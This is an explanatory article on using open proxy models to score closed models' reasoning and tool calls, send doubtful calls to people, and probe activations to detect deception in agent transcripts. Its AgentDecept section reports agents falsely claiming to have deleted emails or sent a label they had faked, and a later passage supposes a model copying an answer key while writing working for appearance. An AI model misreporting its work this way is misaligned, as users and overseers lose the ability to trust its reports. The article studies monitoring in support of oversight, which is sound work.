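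Some models write reasoning that is harder for other models to follow, and the best problem solvers are often among them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning texts from twelve open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave increasingly long portions of each text to two small models, with about 4 billion and 1 billion parameters, and averaged the small models' accuracy over all portions. They used only problems that all twelve models had solved, so a low score reflects an unhelpful text rather than a wrong one.

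| Writer | Its own accuracy | Rank for usefulness to small readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 11 |

The most accurate writer, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last in how useful its text was to other models. It writes concisely and presumably skips steps that a small reader model needs. Longer texts were generally more useful, but length didn't explain the whole ranking. Copying the answer didn't explain it either, because the ranking stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues left out all portions in which the correct answer had already appeared.

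The two small reader models produced nearly the same ranking of the writer models, and the rankings from stronger readers largely matched it. Legibility therefore seems to depend mostly on the writer, so switching to another proxy probably wouldn't help a customer much with a terse closed model. Roytburg and colleagues left closed models out because their interfaces return only summaries, so nobody knows where they would rank.

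In mathematics, more useful texts were also easier to check. When a small model judged whether a text was right, its warnings were more often correct for texts from models that ranked high on usefulness. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for text length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a step of arithmetic but cannot check a scientific fact it hasn't learned.

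Tests with planted errors overstated how well the small model detects real ones. On mathematics texts by gpt-oss-120b, its F1 score was 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for real failures, although the real failures came from harder problems. F1 combines the share of errors the model caught with the share of its warnings that were right.

How well a model uses another model's reasoning depends on its own ability, which its size doesn't reliably predict. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, correct reasoning fixed 81% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong arithmetic answers, but only 49% of a 10-billion-parameter Falcon model's. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was 99% on arithmetic but 45% on science questions.

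### Choosing a proxy

A customer can test how a candidate proxy uses reasoning text with a few dozen questions whose answers they know. They can first give it the questions without any reasoning text. If it is already confident, its confidence doesn't measure the closed model's progress on those questions. They can then remove every sentence in the reasoning text that states an answer. If the proxy's confidence no longer rises, it was copying, and a text search may work as well. Last, they can give it reasoning that led the closed model to a wrong answer, preferably through a real mistake rather than a planted one. If the proxy is as confident after reading this as it is after reading correct reasoning, it can't help judge whether an answer is right.

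A small proxy is a reasonable choice for early exit on problems with short answers, since recognizing a stated answer takes little ability and the proxy has to use little compute. Judging correctness requires a proxy that could solve the problem itself, or at least check the steps. There may be no such open model for the hardest questions that people send to closed models.

An open model from the closed model's developer is worth trying first, given the results within model families. OpenAI has released gpt-oss and Google has released Gemma, but no published test appears to show that either uses the reasoning text of its developer's closed models better than other proxies do. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing a proxy because they are weak evidence of how easily wrong or irrelevant text misleads a model.

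## Scoring answers and tool calls with the proxy's probabilities

Current closed models often return no reasoning text, but the software that runs an agent always receives the action the agent proposes. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a proxy to score these proposed actions. The proxy reads the context (the conversation and earlier tool results), the descriptions of the available tools, and the proposed tool call. It doesn't read the closed model's reasoning, so the scores don't depend on how much of that reasoning the company releases.

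The three Amazon researchers tested the method on three open models and two sizes of a closed model, A1 and A2. They don't name the closed model's maker. Their main proxies were Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion.

### Four readings of one call

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "The lamp in order 5521 arrived broken, please refund it." The context shows three recent orders. The agent proposes this call:

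`issue_refund(order = 5521, method = "original card")`

The software can take four numbers from the proxy.

1. **The probability of "yes".** The software asks the proxy whether the call is correct and compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no". If they are 0.72 and 0.08, the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.
2. **The likelihood of each argument value.** The software feeds the call to the proxy as if the proxy had written it, and reads the log-probabilities of the tokens in "5521" and "original card". It ignores brackets and parameter names, which the format dictates. If the agent had written 5512, the proxy would probably give those digits a low probability.
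3. **The same likelihood minus the likelihood without the request.** The software removes the customer's message, reads the value again and subtracts:

 score = log P(value | request included) − log P(value | request withheld)

4. **The preference for the chosen tool.** The software compares `issue_refund` with four sibling tools, such as ones that send a replacement or cancel an order.

The third reading corrects for values that are likely regardless of the request. With three orders in the context, the proxy might give 5521 a probability of 0.3 without the request and 0.9 with it, so the score is log 0.9 − log 0.3 = 1.10. The refund method is a default whose probability is 0.55 without the request and 0.60 with it, so it scores only 0.09. The score measures how much the request supports a value, which is related to correctness but not the same. The default may still be right, since the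 customer didn't mention a method.

Each of these readings requires the proxy to write at most one token. The first reading took 0.12 seconds and the second 0.16 with a 14-billion-parameter proxy reading about 1,500 tokens on one graphics card. The first works through any interface that returns log-probabilities for generated text. The second and third need the probabilities of text the software supplies, so the customer will often have to run the proxy themselves.

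### Which errors each reading catches

Zhao and colleagues predicted that the "yes" probability would be best at catching calls that are wrong as a whole, and that the likelihoods would be best at catching wrong argument values. The AUROCs below are for the 32-billion-parameter proxy scoring A1. The labels come from running the code or comparing calls with known solutions, not from another model.

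| Test set | "Yes" probability | Value likelihood | Likelihood minus no-request likelihood | A1's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, coding tasks in simulated apps | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL base, multi-turn function calls | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL v3, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| NESTFUL, calls that use earlier results | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
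| BFCL with a required argument withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| xLAM, single calls | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The results only partly support the prediction. The "yes" probability was clearly best on AppWorld and BFCL base, but it also tied for first on BFCL v3, where the risk was supposed to lie in the arguments. A separate check on NESTFUL gives better support, because the value likelihood correlated at 0.41 with the share of argument values that were right, compared with 0.02 for the "yes" probability. On a test set where the right function was missing, comparing sibling tools scored 0.681, while the "yes" probability scored 0.592.

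A customer usually doesn't know in advance what kind of error to expect, so Zhao and colleagues recommend ranking the calls by each reading and averaging the ranks. They report that, over six test sets, this combination was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while a single reading could be up to 0.18 below it. The 0.019 looks too favourable because, on the test set with a withheld argument, it seems to use a trained combination's score of 0.697, while the plain average they recommend scored only about 0.62. That would put the plain average's largest shortfall nearer 0.08, which is still less than half the 0.18 for a single reading.

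### Scoring a plain answer

The likelihood reading also works on answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one open model's answer to a second model and computed how surprising the second model found it:

surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two tokens of an answer, the surprise is about 3.3. If it assigns 0.9 to both, the surprise is about 1.1.

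On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, scoring answers with the second model's probabilities predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy. The second model can assign a low probability to an answer that the answering model gives with full confidence. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where the AUROCs were 0.623 and 0.584.

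Leaving out the reasoning made little difference. In a subset of the GSM8K experiments, Gorbett and Jana used the surprise to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model. Scoring only the final answer recovered 66.5% of the possible gain in accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the full working.

Some of this won't carry over to a strong closed model, because in every pair tested the second model was at least as accurate as the first, while a customer's proxy is usually weaker than the closed model. The method also needs the two models to make different mistakes. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

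When there is time, it may be better to have the proxy solve the problem and compare answers. On GSM8K, checking whether a second model's answer matched the first's had an AUROC of 0.898. The proxy must be able to solve the problem, and solving it takes much more computation than reading an answer.

### Comparison with the closed model's stated confidence

A customer can ask the closed model how confident it is, but agents tend to overrate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three closed models fix 100 software problems, then had a second agent built on the same model estimate whether each fix was right.

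| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64 when the agent was asked to look for bugs first, though with 100 tasks the increase could be due to chance. These models date from before February 2026, and newer ones may judge themselves more accurately.

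The best result in *Proxy Confidence* is also on hard code. On 139 of A1's solutions to LiveCodeBench programming problems, the proxy's "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for A1's stated confidence. The proxy, chosen to be unrelated to A1, was a large open model from the same line as one of the strongest open models available, so the result isn't evidence that a small proxy can judge hard code.

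Zhao and colleagues report several other AUROCs for the same reading on LiveCodeBench. It was 0.836 when they calibrated the score on other datasets, and 0.851 on the items they used to compare it with resampling. In an appendix comparing ways of asking for the verdict, a plain request gave 0.783. They also report a paired advantage of 0.213 over stated confidence, although the difference between the two AUROCs, 0.825 and 0.598, is 0.227. Overall, the AUROC was about 0.8 and the advantage about 0.2.

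On most other tasks the advantage was much smaller. Across five test sets with 2,439 items, the "yes" probability from the 32-billion-parameter proxy beat stated confidence by an average of 0.022, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.043. That average overstates the advantage a little because it leaves out the test set with a withheld argument, on which the proxy did slightly worse than the closed model.

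In several cases the proxy only tied:

- On AppWorld, it scored 0.919 for A2, whose own stated confidence scored 0.914.
- On database queries, it scored 0.733 and the stated confidence 0.715.
- For the three open models, the "yes" probability was about as good as their stated confidence on BFCL. On xLAM, though, the third reading beat their stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

A proxy is therefore most useful when the closed model's stated confidence is unreliable. Before setting up a proxy, a customer can check this by comparing the model's stated confidence with the known outcomes of a few hundred tasks.

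### Probabilities or a stated number

A small proxy may beat a larger model's stated confidence because its probabilities carry information that is lost when a model states its confidence as a number. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen3-32B's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, with its own log-probability for the verdict. The log-probability's AUROC was higher by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six test sets, and by 0.02 on the sixth, the one with the withheld argument.

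They attribute the gain to access to probabilities, since the model's ability is the same in both cases. But the model also had to answer yes or no instead of giving a number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a cleaner test on the same model, in which the model states a number both times and the second score also uses the probabilities it assigns to the digits. Using these probabilities raised the average AUROC over four classification datasets by only 0.009. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but much of the larger gain may come from asking a yes-or-no question.

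The text before an answer also affects how useful its probabilities are. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured the probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, between the two. These models were scoring their own answers, but the result probably applies to proxies too, so the software should give the proxy the same instructions the closed model received, including any system prompt.

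### Comparison with resampling the closed model

Another option is to send the closed model the same request several times and check whether it proposes the same call each time. Zhao and colleagues did this five times per request on xLAM. A1 and A2 repeated the same call in 94 to 96% of the samples, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the proxy's likelihood readings.

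Repetition can keep agreement's AUROC low even when every warning is right. Suppose 30 of 100 calls are wrong and the closed model varies its call on only five requests, all of them among the 30. Agreement ranks those five correctly, but the other 25 wrong calls tie with every right one. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is 5/30 × 1 + 25/30 × 0.5 = 0.58.

Two of the open models varied more, and resampling scored 0.76 to 0.81 on them. Neither the best single reading nor the combined score clearly beat that. The proxy still needed less compute, because it reads each call once while resampling generates five new ones.

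Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) explain the repetition in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. In function calls by eight open models, the average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. A model may give a slightly lower probability to the one token where it goes wrong and still write that token in all ten samples. The likelihood of a single call reflects that lower probability, and it had an AUROC of 0.76 on a mix of tasks, compared with 0.72 for entropy over ten samples. With 30 samples, or with more random sampling, entropy did roughly as well as likelihood on requests that the available functions could answer.

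Closed models don't always make the same tool calls when they repeat a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models, five of them closed, ten times on each of 19 small tasks. At the usual randomness setting, the tool-call arguments in two runs overlapped by only 69% on average. Most of this variation was harmless, such as a differently worded search, and it didn't predict failure. Variation in the sequence of tools did predict failure, as agents with consistent sequences were right 90% of the time and the others 61%.

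It can therefore help to resample the whole task. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared an agent's run with three further runs of the same task, and this was often the best predictor of success among the methods tested, with AUROCs up to 0.87. In one of the settings, resampling only the next action gave an AUROC of at most 0.588. But a customer can't let the agent issue a real refund three more times to compare runs, so resampling the whole task requires a simulated environment as well as the extra runs.

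The customer can also vary the prompt. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, reworded and reordered prompts, measured how much the answers changed, and trained a simple classifier on answers marked right or wrong. A classifier trained on one model's answers also worked for other models on the same dataset. This method still misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of the prompt. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that comparing only the text of different models' answers catches many of these errors.

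### When a high likelihood means a wrong call

A likelihood score can also rank a wrong call above the correct one. Suppose this shop refunds most orders to the original card but must refund voucher purchases as store credit. The proxy may give "original card" a probability of 0.6 and "store credit" 0.2 even when the order used a voucher. If the agent then wrongly refunds the card, its call gets a higher score than the correct one would. If most errors in a dataset are like this, calls with high likelihoods are wrong more often than calls with low ones, and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

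This isn't rare. Bouchard and Chauhan tested scores based on agents' own token probabilities in 240 combinations of score, model and task. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of them, and in 21 of those 91 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

Such a score still carries information, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65. Zhao and colleagues decide whether to reverse each score by checking it on a separate set of calls labeled right or wrong. They warn that the direction has to be set again for each kind of task. If the customer chooses the wrong direction, the software approves the worst calls and holds back the best.

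The method is "training-free" only in that nobody trains the proxy. It still needs labelled calls to choose the direction of a reading, and a weak reading requires more of them. The value likelihood had an AUROC of 0.573 on the test set with a withheld argument. With 50 right and 50 wrong calls, chance moves a measured AUROC by about 0.06, so the customer would pick the wrong direction roughly one time in ten. With 200 of each, the risk falls below 1%. A reading with an AUROC of 0.75 requires far fewer labelled calls.

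### How large the proxy has to be

The value likelihood worked about as well with the smaller proxy as with the larger one. Zhao and colleagues compared the two Qwen3 models on six combinations of test set and closed model, and the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.015. The third reading's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower with the smaller model on the two combinations they tried.

The "yes" probability depends more on the proxy's size, and the larger proxy was clearly better in six of nine combinations. Gorbett and Jana found the same weakness in smaller models. When they asked verifiers with up to 8 billion parameters whether an answer was correct, the AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53 on three of four test sets. On those three sets, using the same verifiers' surprise at the answers gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76. Small models seem able to detect an unusual value even when they can't assess a whole answer.

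How the software obtains the verdict can matter as much as the proxy's size. On BFCL base, the 32-billion-parameter proxy scored 0.733 when it wrote its own reply and 0.620 when the software supplied "yes" and "no" and compared their probabilities. Halving the proxy's size lowered the score there by 0.077. On xLAM, the verdict scored near chance when the software supplied the replies, so the 0.720 in the table above may partly reflect formatting quirks.

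A 14-billion-parameter proxy is therefore enough for checking argument values, but a 32-billion-parameter one is safer for the other readings. Nobody has tested these readings of tool calls with proxies under 14 billion parameters.

### Sending doubtful calls to a person

The software can let high-scoring tool calls run and send the rest to a person. Zhao and colleagues measured how accurate the accepted calls were when the software accepted only the higher-scoring half.

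| Test set | All calls right | Accepted half right |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| xLAM | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| xLAM, planted errors | 54.2% | 84.3% |
| NESTFUL, planted errors | 61.3% | 83.2% |

Planted errors are easier to find, so the first two rows are a better guide to real use. Out of 1,000 BFCL calls, about 308 are wrong. The software sends 500 calls to a person, who has to check about 320 correct ones to find about 180 errors. It accepts the other 500 without review, including about 128 wrong ones. This is better than choosing calls for review at random, but it falls well short of a safety guarantee.

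It also assumes that the person pays attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding tool's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so many of the approvals will be right. But a reviewer who approved 97% of the 500 BFCL calls would reject only 15 and miss at least 165 of the 180 errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond some point, sending more calls to people makes a system less safe, because each one uses up attention. A proxy's ranking can help by limiting the number of reviews. When Zhao and colleagues planted one error in each xLAM run and allowed one review, choosing the call by score led to a repair 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a random call.

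Zhao and colleagues suggest running the proxy alongside the tool so that it adds no delay, and letting the call proceed if the proxy doesn't respond in time. That is fine for a search, but a refund may be sent before the score arrives. For actions that are hard to undo, the software should wait the extra sixth of a second for the score and hold the call if none comes.

### Returning the score to the agent

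The software can instead add the score to the tool's result, so the closed model receives it before its next step. This can prompt the model to correct a bad call but can't prevent one, because the call has already run.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with A2 on 193 tasks in NL2BASH, where the agent writes shell commands, and 417 tasks in AppWorld. As a control, they also showed the agent a random number between 0 and 1 instead of the score.

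| What the agent saw | NL2BASH tasks solved | AppWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, without a number | 38.9% | – |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| "Yes" probability | 43.0% | – |
| Value likelihood | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On NL2BASH, the combined score beat the random number by 7.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. On AppWorld, random numbers helped just as much as the combined score, so the score's content made no detectable difference. Perhaps any number made the agent check its work more. Without the random-number comparison, the combined score would seem to work on both benchmarks.

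The likely reason is that AppWorld's tasks use Python code, which usually stops with an error message when it fails, and that message already alerts the agent to the problem. But a faulty shell command often returns a plausible but wrong file count. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps gave no error text. The displayed score also predicted task success better on NL2BASH, with an AUROC of 0.64, than on AppWorld, where it was no better than chance.

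The random-number control isn't perfect, because the real scores stayed mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 while the random ones covered the whole range, and the agent may have reacted to very low numbers. Shuffling the real scores among the calls would be a fairer control. Zhao and colleagues did this in another experiment, in which the agent reviewed its calls after finishing. Correctly placed scores worked better than shuffled ones on xLAM, where the agent had no results to check its calls against, but made no difference on NESTFUL and BFCL, where it had them.

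A good score can also fail to improve anything. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates the change in accuracy into two parts:

change = share of tasks rescued − share of tasks broken

On NL2BASH, the combined score rescued 29 tasks and broke 6, for a net gain of 23 out of 193, or 11.9 points. The formula for net gain doesn't include the AUROC. In one of Sethi's experiments, retries triggered by a score with an AUROC of 0.990 changed no outcomes and more than quadrupled the number of model calls. Detecting a wrong call helps only if the agent, or someone else, can find a better one.

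### Errors that the call does not show

All four readings compare the call with the text around it, so they can't reveal an error that depends on something outside that text. For example, the call to refund order 5521 matches the customer's request exactly, but if the shop already refunded the order yesterday and the context doesn't include that record, the call is wrong and every reading will still be high. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about such cases.

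The proxy also can't score a call that the agent never makes. If the shop's policy requires a fraud check before a refund, each call the agent makes may look fine even though it skipped the check. Failures of this kind dominate τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and Zhao and colleagues don't use this benchmark to test their scores for single calls.

Fixed rules in ordinary software can catch some of these errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines a cheap model on airline customer-service tasks, where it succeeded in 29.6% of single runs but solved only 8% of tasks in all five attempts. Runs that broke the airline's policy produced no tool error, so nothing alerted the operator. A program can look up the booking and block a forbidden change every time, whatever the proxy's score. But someone has to know the rule and write it down first, so the proxy is left to catch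 errors that no rule covers.

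## Reading the proxy's activations while it replays a transcript

An agent can make sensible tool calls and still misreport the results. Suppose the shop's refund tool returns an error for order 5521, but the agent tells the customer, "Your refund is on its way." The tool call was right, so the log-probability scores don't flag the false statement that follows it.

A proxy can read the whole transcript, including the report, and a probe can search the proxy's activations for signs of a false claim. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this on transcripts from Google's closed Gemini models. Theirs appears to be the only published study that probes an open model's activations as it replays a closed model's transcripts. The method needs no raw reasoning text, so a customer could use it with current closed models.

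### From transcript to alarm

1. The software converts the closed model's transcript, with the user's messages, the tool results and the agent's replies, into the proxy's chat format.
2. The proxy processes this text without writing anything.
3. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations. The software records this list, **h**, for each token at one or more chosen layers.
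4. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

 score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w** · **h** + b)))

5. The software combines the token scores into one score for the turn or the whole run, often by taking the highest.
6. If that score is above a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

Real lists have thousands of activations. If a list had only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score would be 0.82.

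The probe's weights come from training on replayed transcripts labelled honest or deceptive. To set the threshold, the customer scores a set of honest turns and picks the value that only, say, 2% of them exceed.

### What the agents did

AgentDecept has 477 tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a notice from a compliance department, a corrupted file or a limit on queries, but always leaves it an honest option. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query allowance, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

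In another task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It received a higher task-completion score than another agent that admitted the problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models. Among runs with a clear verdict, 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were deceptive, compared with 16.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5.

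The verdicts came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. It first extracted quotations showing what the agent had claimed and what the tools had returned, then judged the run from those quotations. It did this three times for each run, and at least two of the three verdicts had to agree. It sorted deceptive runs into three kinds:

- **Falsification:** the agent makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
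- **Concealment:** the agent leaves out an important fact it already knew.
- **Equivocation:** the agent uses evasive wording about a problem it had already seen.

Concealment and equivocation require evidence that the agent knew the fact before it wrote the report, but falsification doesn't. Some falsifications may be careless mistakes, although the judge was instructed to excuse innocent errors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that intent is hard to label because a misleading statement can also be a learned reflex, part of a role, or something the model believes. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling only behaviour, so their probes can't be said to detect an intention to deceive.

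### How the probes performed

The proxy was GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote extra dialogues from 12 scenarios, each in a deceptive and an honest version. Zhang and colleagues replayed the real and invented transcripts through the proxy, recorded layer 27 activations at the tokens the agent had written, and trained one probe for each kind of deception. A run's score was its highest token score.

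They report results on 332 real Gemini runs. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes crosses its threshold.

| | Falsification probe | All three combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive runs / other runs | 37 / 295 | 39 / 293 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Caught at 2% false alarms | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Caught at 5% false alarms | 100% | 74.4% |

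The combined detector had only two more deceptive runs to find, so the test provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught 14 runs, while the falsification probe alone caught 21. This is probably because the three probes share one allowance for false alarms, so each must use a stricter threshold.

With so few deceptive runs, the true value behind the 56.8% could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they separated training runs from test runs. This matters because the 477 tasks are variants of only 257 originals, and a probe does better on a test task if it has trained on a similar variant.

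### Why a high AUROC can mislead

The probe misses four out of five deceptive runs at the strictest threshold, despite its high AUROC of 0.979. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

The false-alarm rates in the table are also per neutral turn, while a customer cares about whole tasks. If each of 20 neutral turns has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one is

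1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught | At least one false alarm in 20 independent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 18% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 33% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% |

At the threshold that catches every falsifying run, nearly two thirds of honest 20-turn runs would set off an alarm.

The turns probably aren't independent, though, and the AUROC can be used to check this. At the 2% threshold, 43% of the deceptive runs score too low to trigger an alarm. If 33% of the honest runs scored above the threshold, they would all outrank those deceptive runs. This would put 0.33 × 0.43 = 14% of the honest-deceptive pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC could be at most 0.86. An AUROC of 0.979 is possible only if at most about 5% of honest runs score above the threshold, assuming it was calculated from whole-run scores. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs,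 or the neutral turns came from transcripts other than the 295 in the test. A customer can avoid the question by setting the threshold on whole honest runs.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when deception is rare. In 1,000 runs with GPT-6 Astra's deception rate, about 17 would be deceptive. If the probe worked as well on that model as on Gemini, it would catch about 10 of them and raise about 49 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 33% per run would produce about 325 false alarms.

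### Activations from reading and from writing

GLM-4.7-Flash only read a transcript of the email task, so its activations may not resemble those of the Gemini model that did the task and wrote the false report. Google can put probes on Gemini itself, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, but Google's customers can't.

The proxy's activations differ from the writer's because the proxy has different weights and hasn't received the writer's hidden reasoning. Reading the text instead of writing it makes little difference, since a model that rereads its own words in the same context computes essentially the same activations as when it wrote them. Wording matters too. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that a probe can score a model's own text very differently from text with the same meaning that someone else wrote.

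Even so, a probe can do well on another model's text if it detects something visible in the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on five open models to flag invented names, dates and citations. They trained each probe on its own model's text, then tested it on text written by the other four. Its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. They conclude that the probes mostly use features of factual text that don't depend on which model wrote it.

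Larger reading models were better at detecting invented details, but every reading model did worse on text written by larger models, perhaps because it lacked the relevant knowledge. A customer's proxy is usually smaller than the closed model, which makes detection harder. Even the best probes detected only about 70% of the invented details at a 10% false-alarm rate.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested how much worse a probe performs when it uses another model's activations. Their probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or another model that had read the same question. On full test sets, both kinds of probe did about equally well. That could be because the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so Ashuach and colleagues also looked at questions that only one of two models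 got right. On those, probes using the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Using a proxy may therefore make error prediction only slightly worse, but this test didn't involve deception.

Whether the transcript contains evidence of a deception affects whether a proxy can detect it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective ones, which depend on what the model believes. The false refund report is contextual because the transcript includes the tool's error message. *Telling FIBS* also reports on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one was telling the truth. Probes on the models' own activations distinguished the two almost perfectly. No probe on a proxy could do this, because the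 proxy computes the same activations when it reads the same denial in the same context.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that deception probes detect intent rather than content. Its experiments probed a model on its own replies. A proxy has no intent to deceive anyone when it reads a transcript, so the argument doesn't apply to replay.

### Whether a text classifier would do as well

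Zhang and colleagues don't compare their probes with a text classifier. A model that reads text can evidently do the same task, because one produced the labels. At best, the probes reproduce the judge's verdicts with fewer resources. That could still be useful, because the probes need only one pass through a single open model, while the judge needs at least six calls per run and a transcript of the same task without the pressure, which a customer wouldn't have.

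A much simpler classifier might also work. Many falsifications probably combine an error in a tool result with a word like "successfully" in the report, and a program that counts words could catch these without a proxy. The probe could also have learned to recognize the type of task rather than deception. For most models, deceptive runs were concentrated in tasks where an authority gave an instruction, and the activations at the agent's words carry information about earlier messages.

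*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this sort of weakness in detectors that check whether a described case breaks a written rule. In one case, a company had kept personal data for 400 days under a 90-day limit. A detector flagged the violation, and still flagged the case after the researchers removed the rule. None of the fast detectors they tested, including their own activation probe, depended on the rule.

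They also compared their probe with a classifier based only on word counts. Across eleven datasets, each held out in turn from training, both had an average AUROC of 0.728. But the probe did much better on the compliance cases (0.783 versus 0.523), and the word-count classifier did much better on one set of legal questions (0.865 versus 0.549).

Probes can beat text classifiers when the wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on an open Llama model classified requests by the capabilities they called for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers.

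A proxy's activations can also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes five open models that reviewed code for security flaws. Their yes-or-no answers were right 49 to 52% of the time, about as good as guessing, while probes on the same models reached 72 to 77%. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of code.

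Activations can add less when the text-based alternative is strong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added a model's own activations to a detector built from the information in its output, which raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In the sabotage tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probes on a model's own activations reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. A proxy's activations might add less than a model's own, since the only information they contain from the closed model comes from its text.

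A customer can test a replay probe much as Sadhu and colleagues tested theirs. The customer can take a transcript in which the refund tool returned an error but the agent reported success, then change the error to a confirmation so that the report is true. If the probe's score stays just as high, the probe is responding to the wording of the report or the type of task, and counting words may work as well as the probe.

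## What an outside overseer can and cannot learn from the text

A proxy measures text, so an overseer can learn from it only what the text gives evidence of. Suppose someone adds the line "Answer key: 8 euros" to the pencil question, and the closed model writes its usual working and answers 8. A decent proxy can indicate that the answer is settled and right, but it can't show why the model gave it. The model may have done the sum, or it may have copied the note and written the working for appearance, and the text could be the same either way.

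### What an outsider gains

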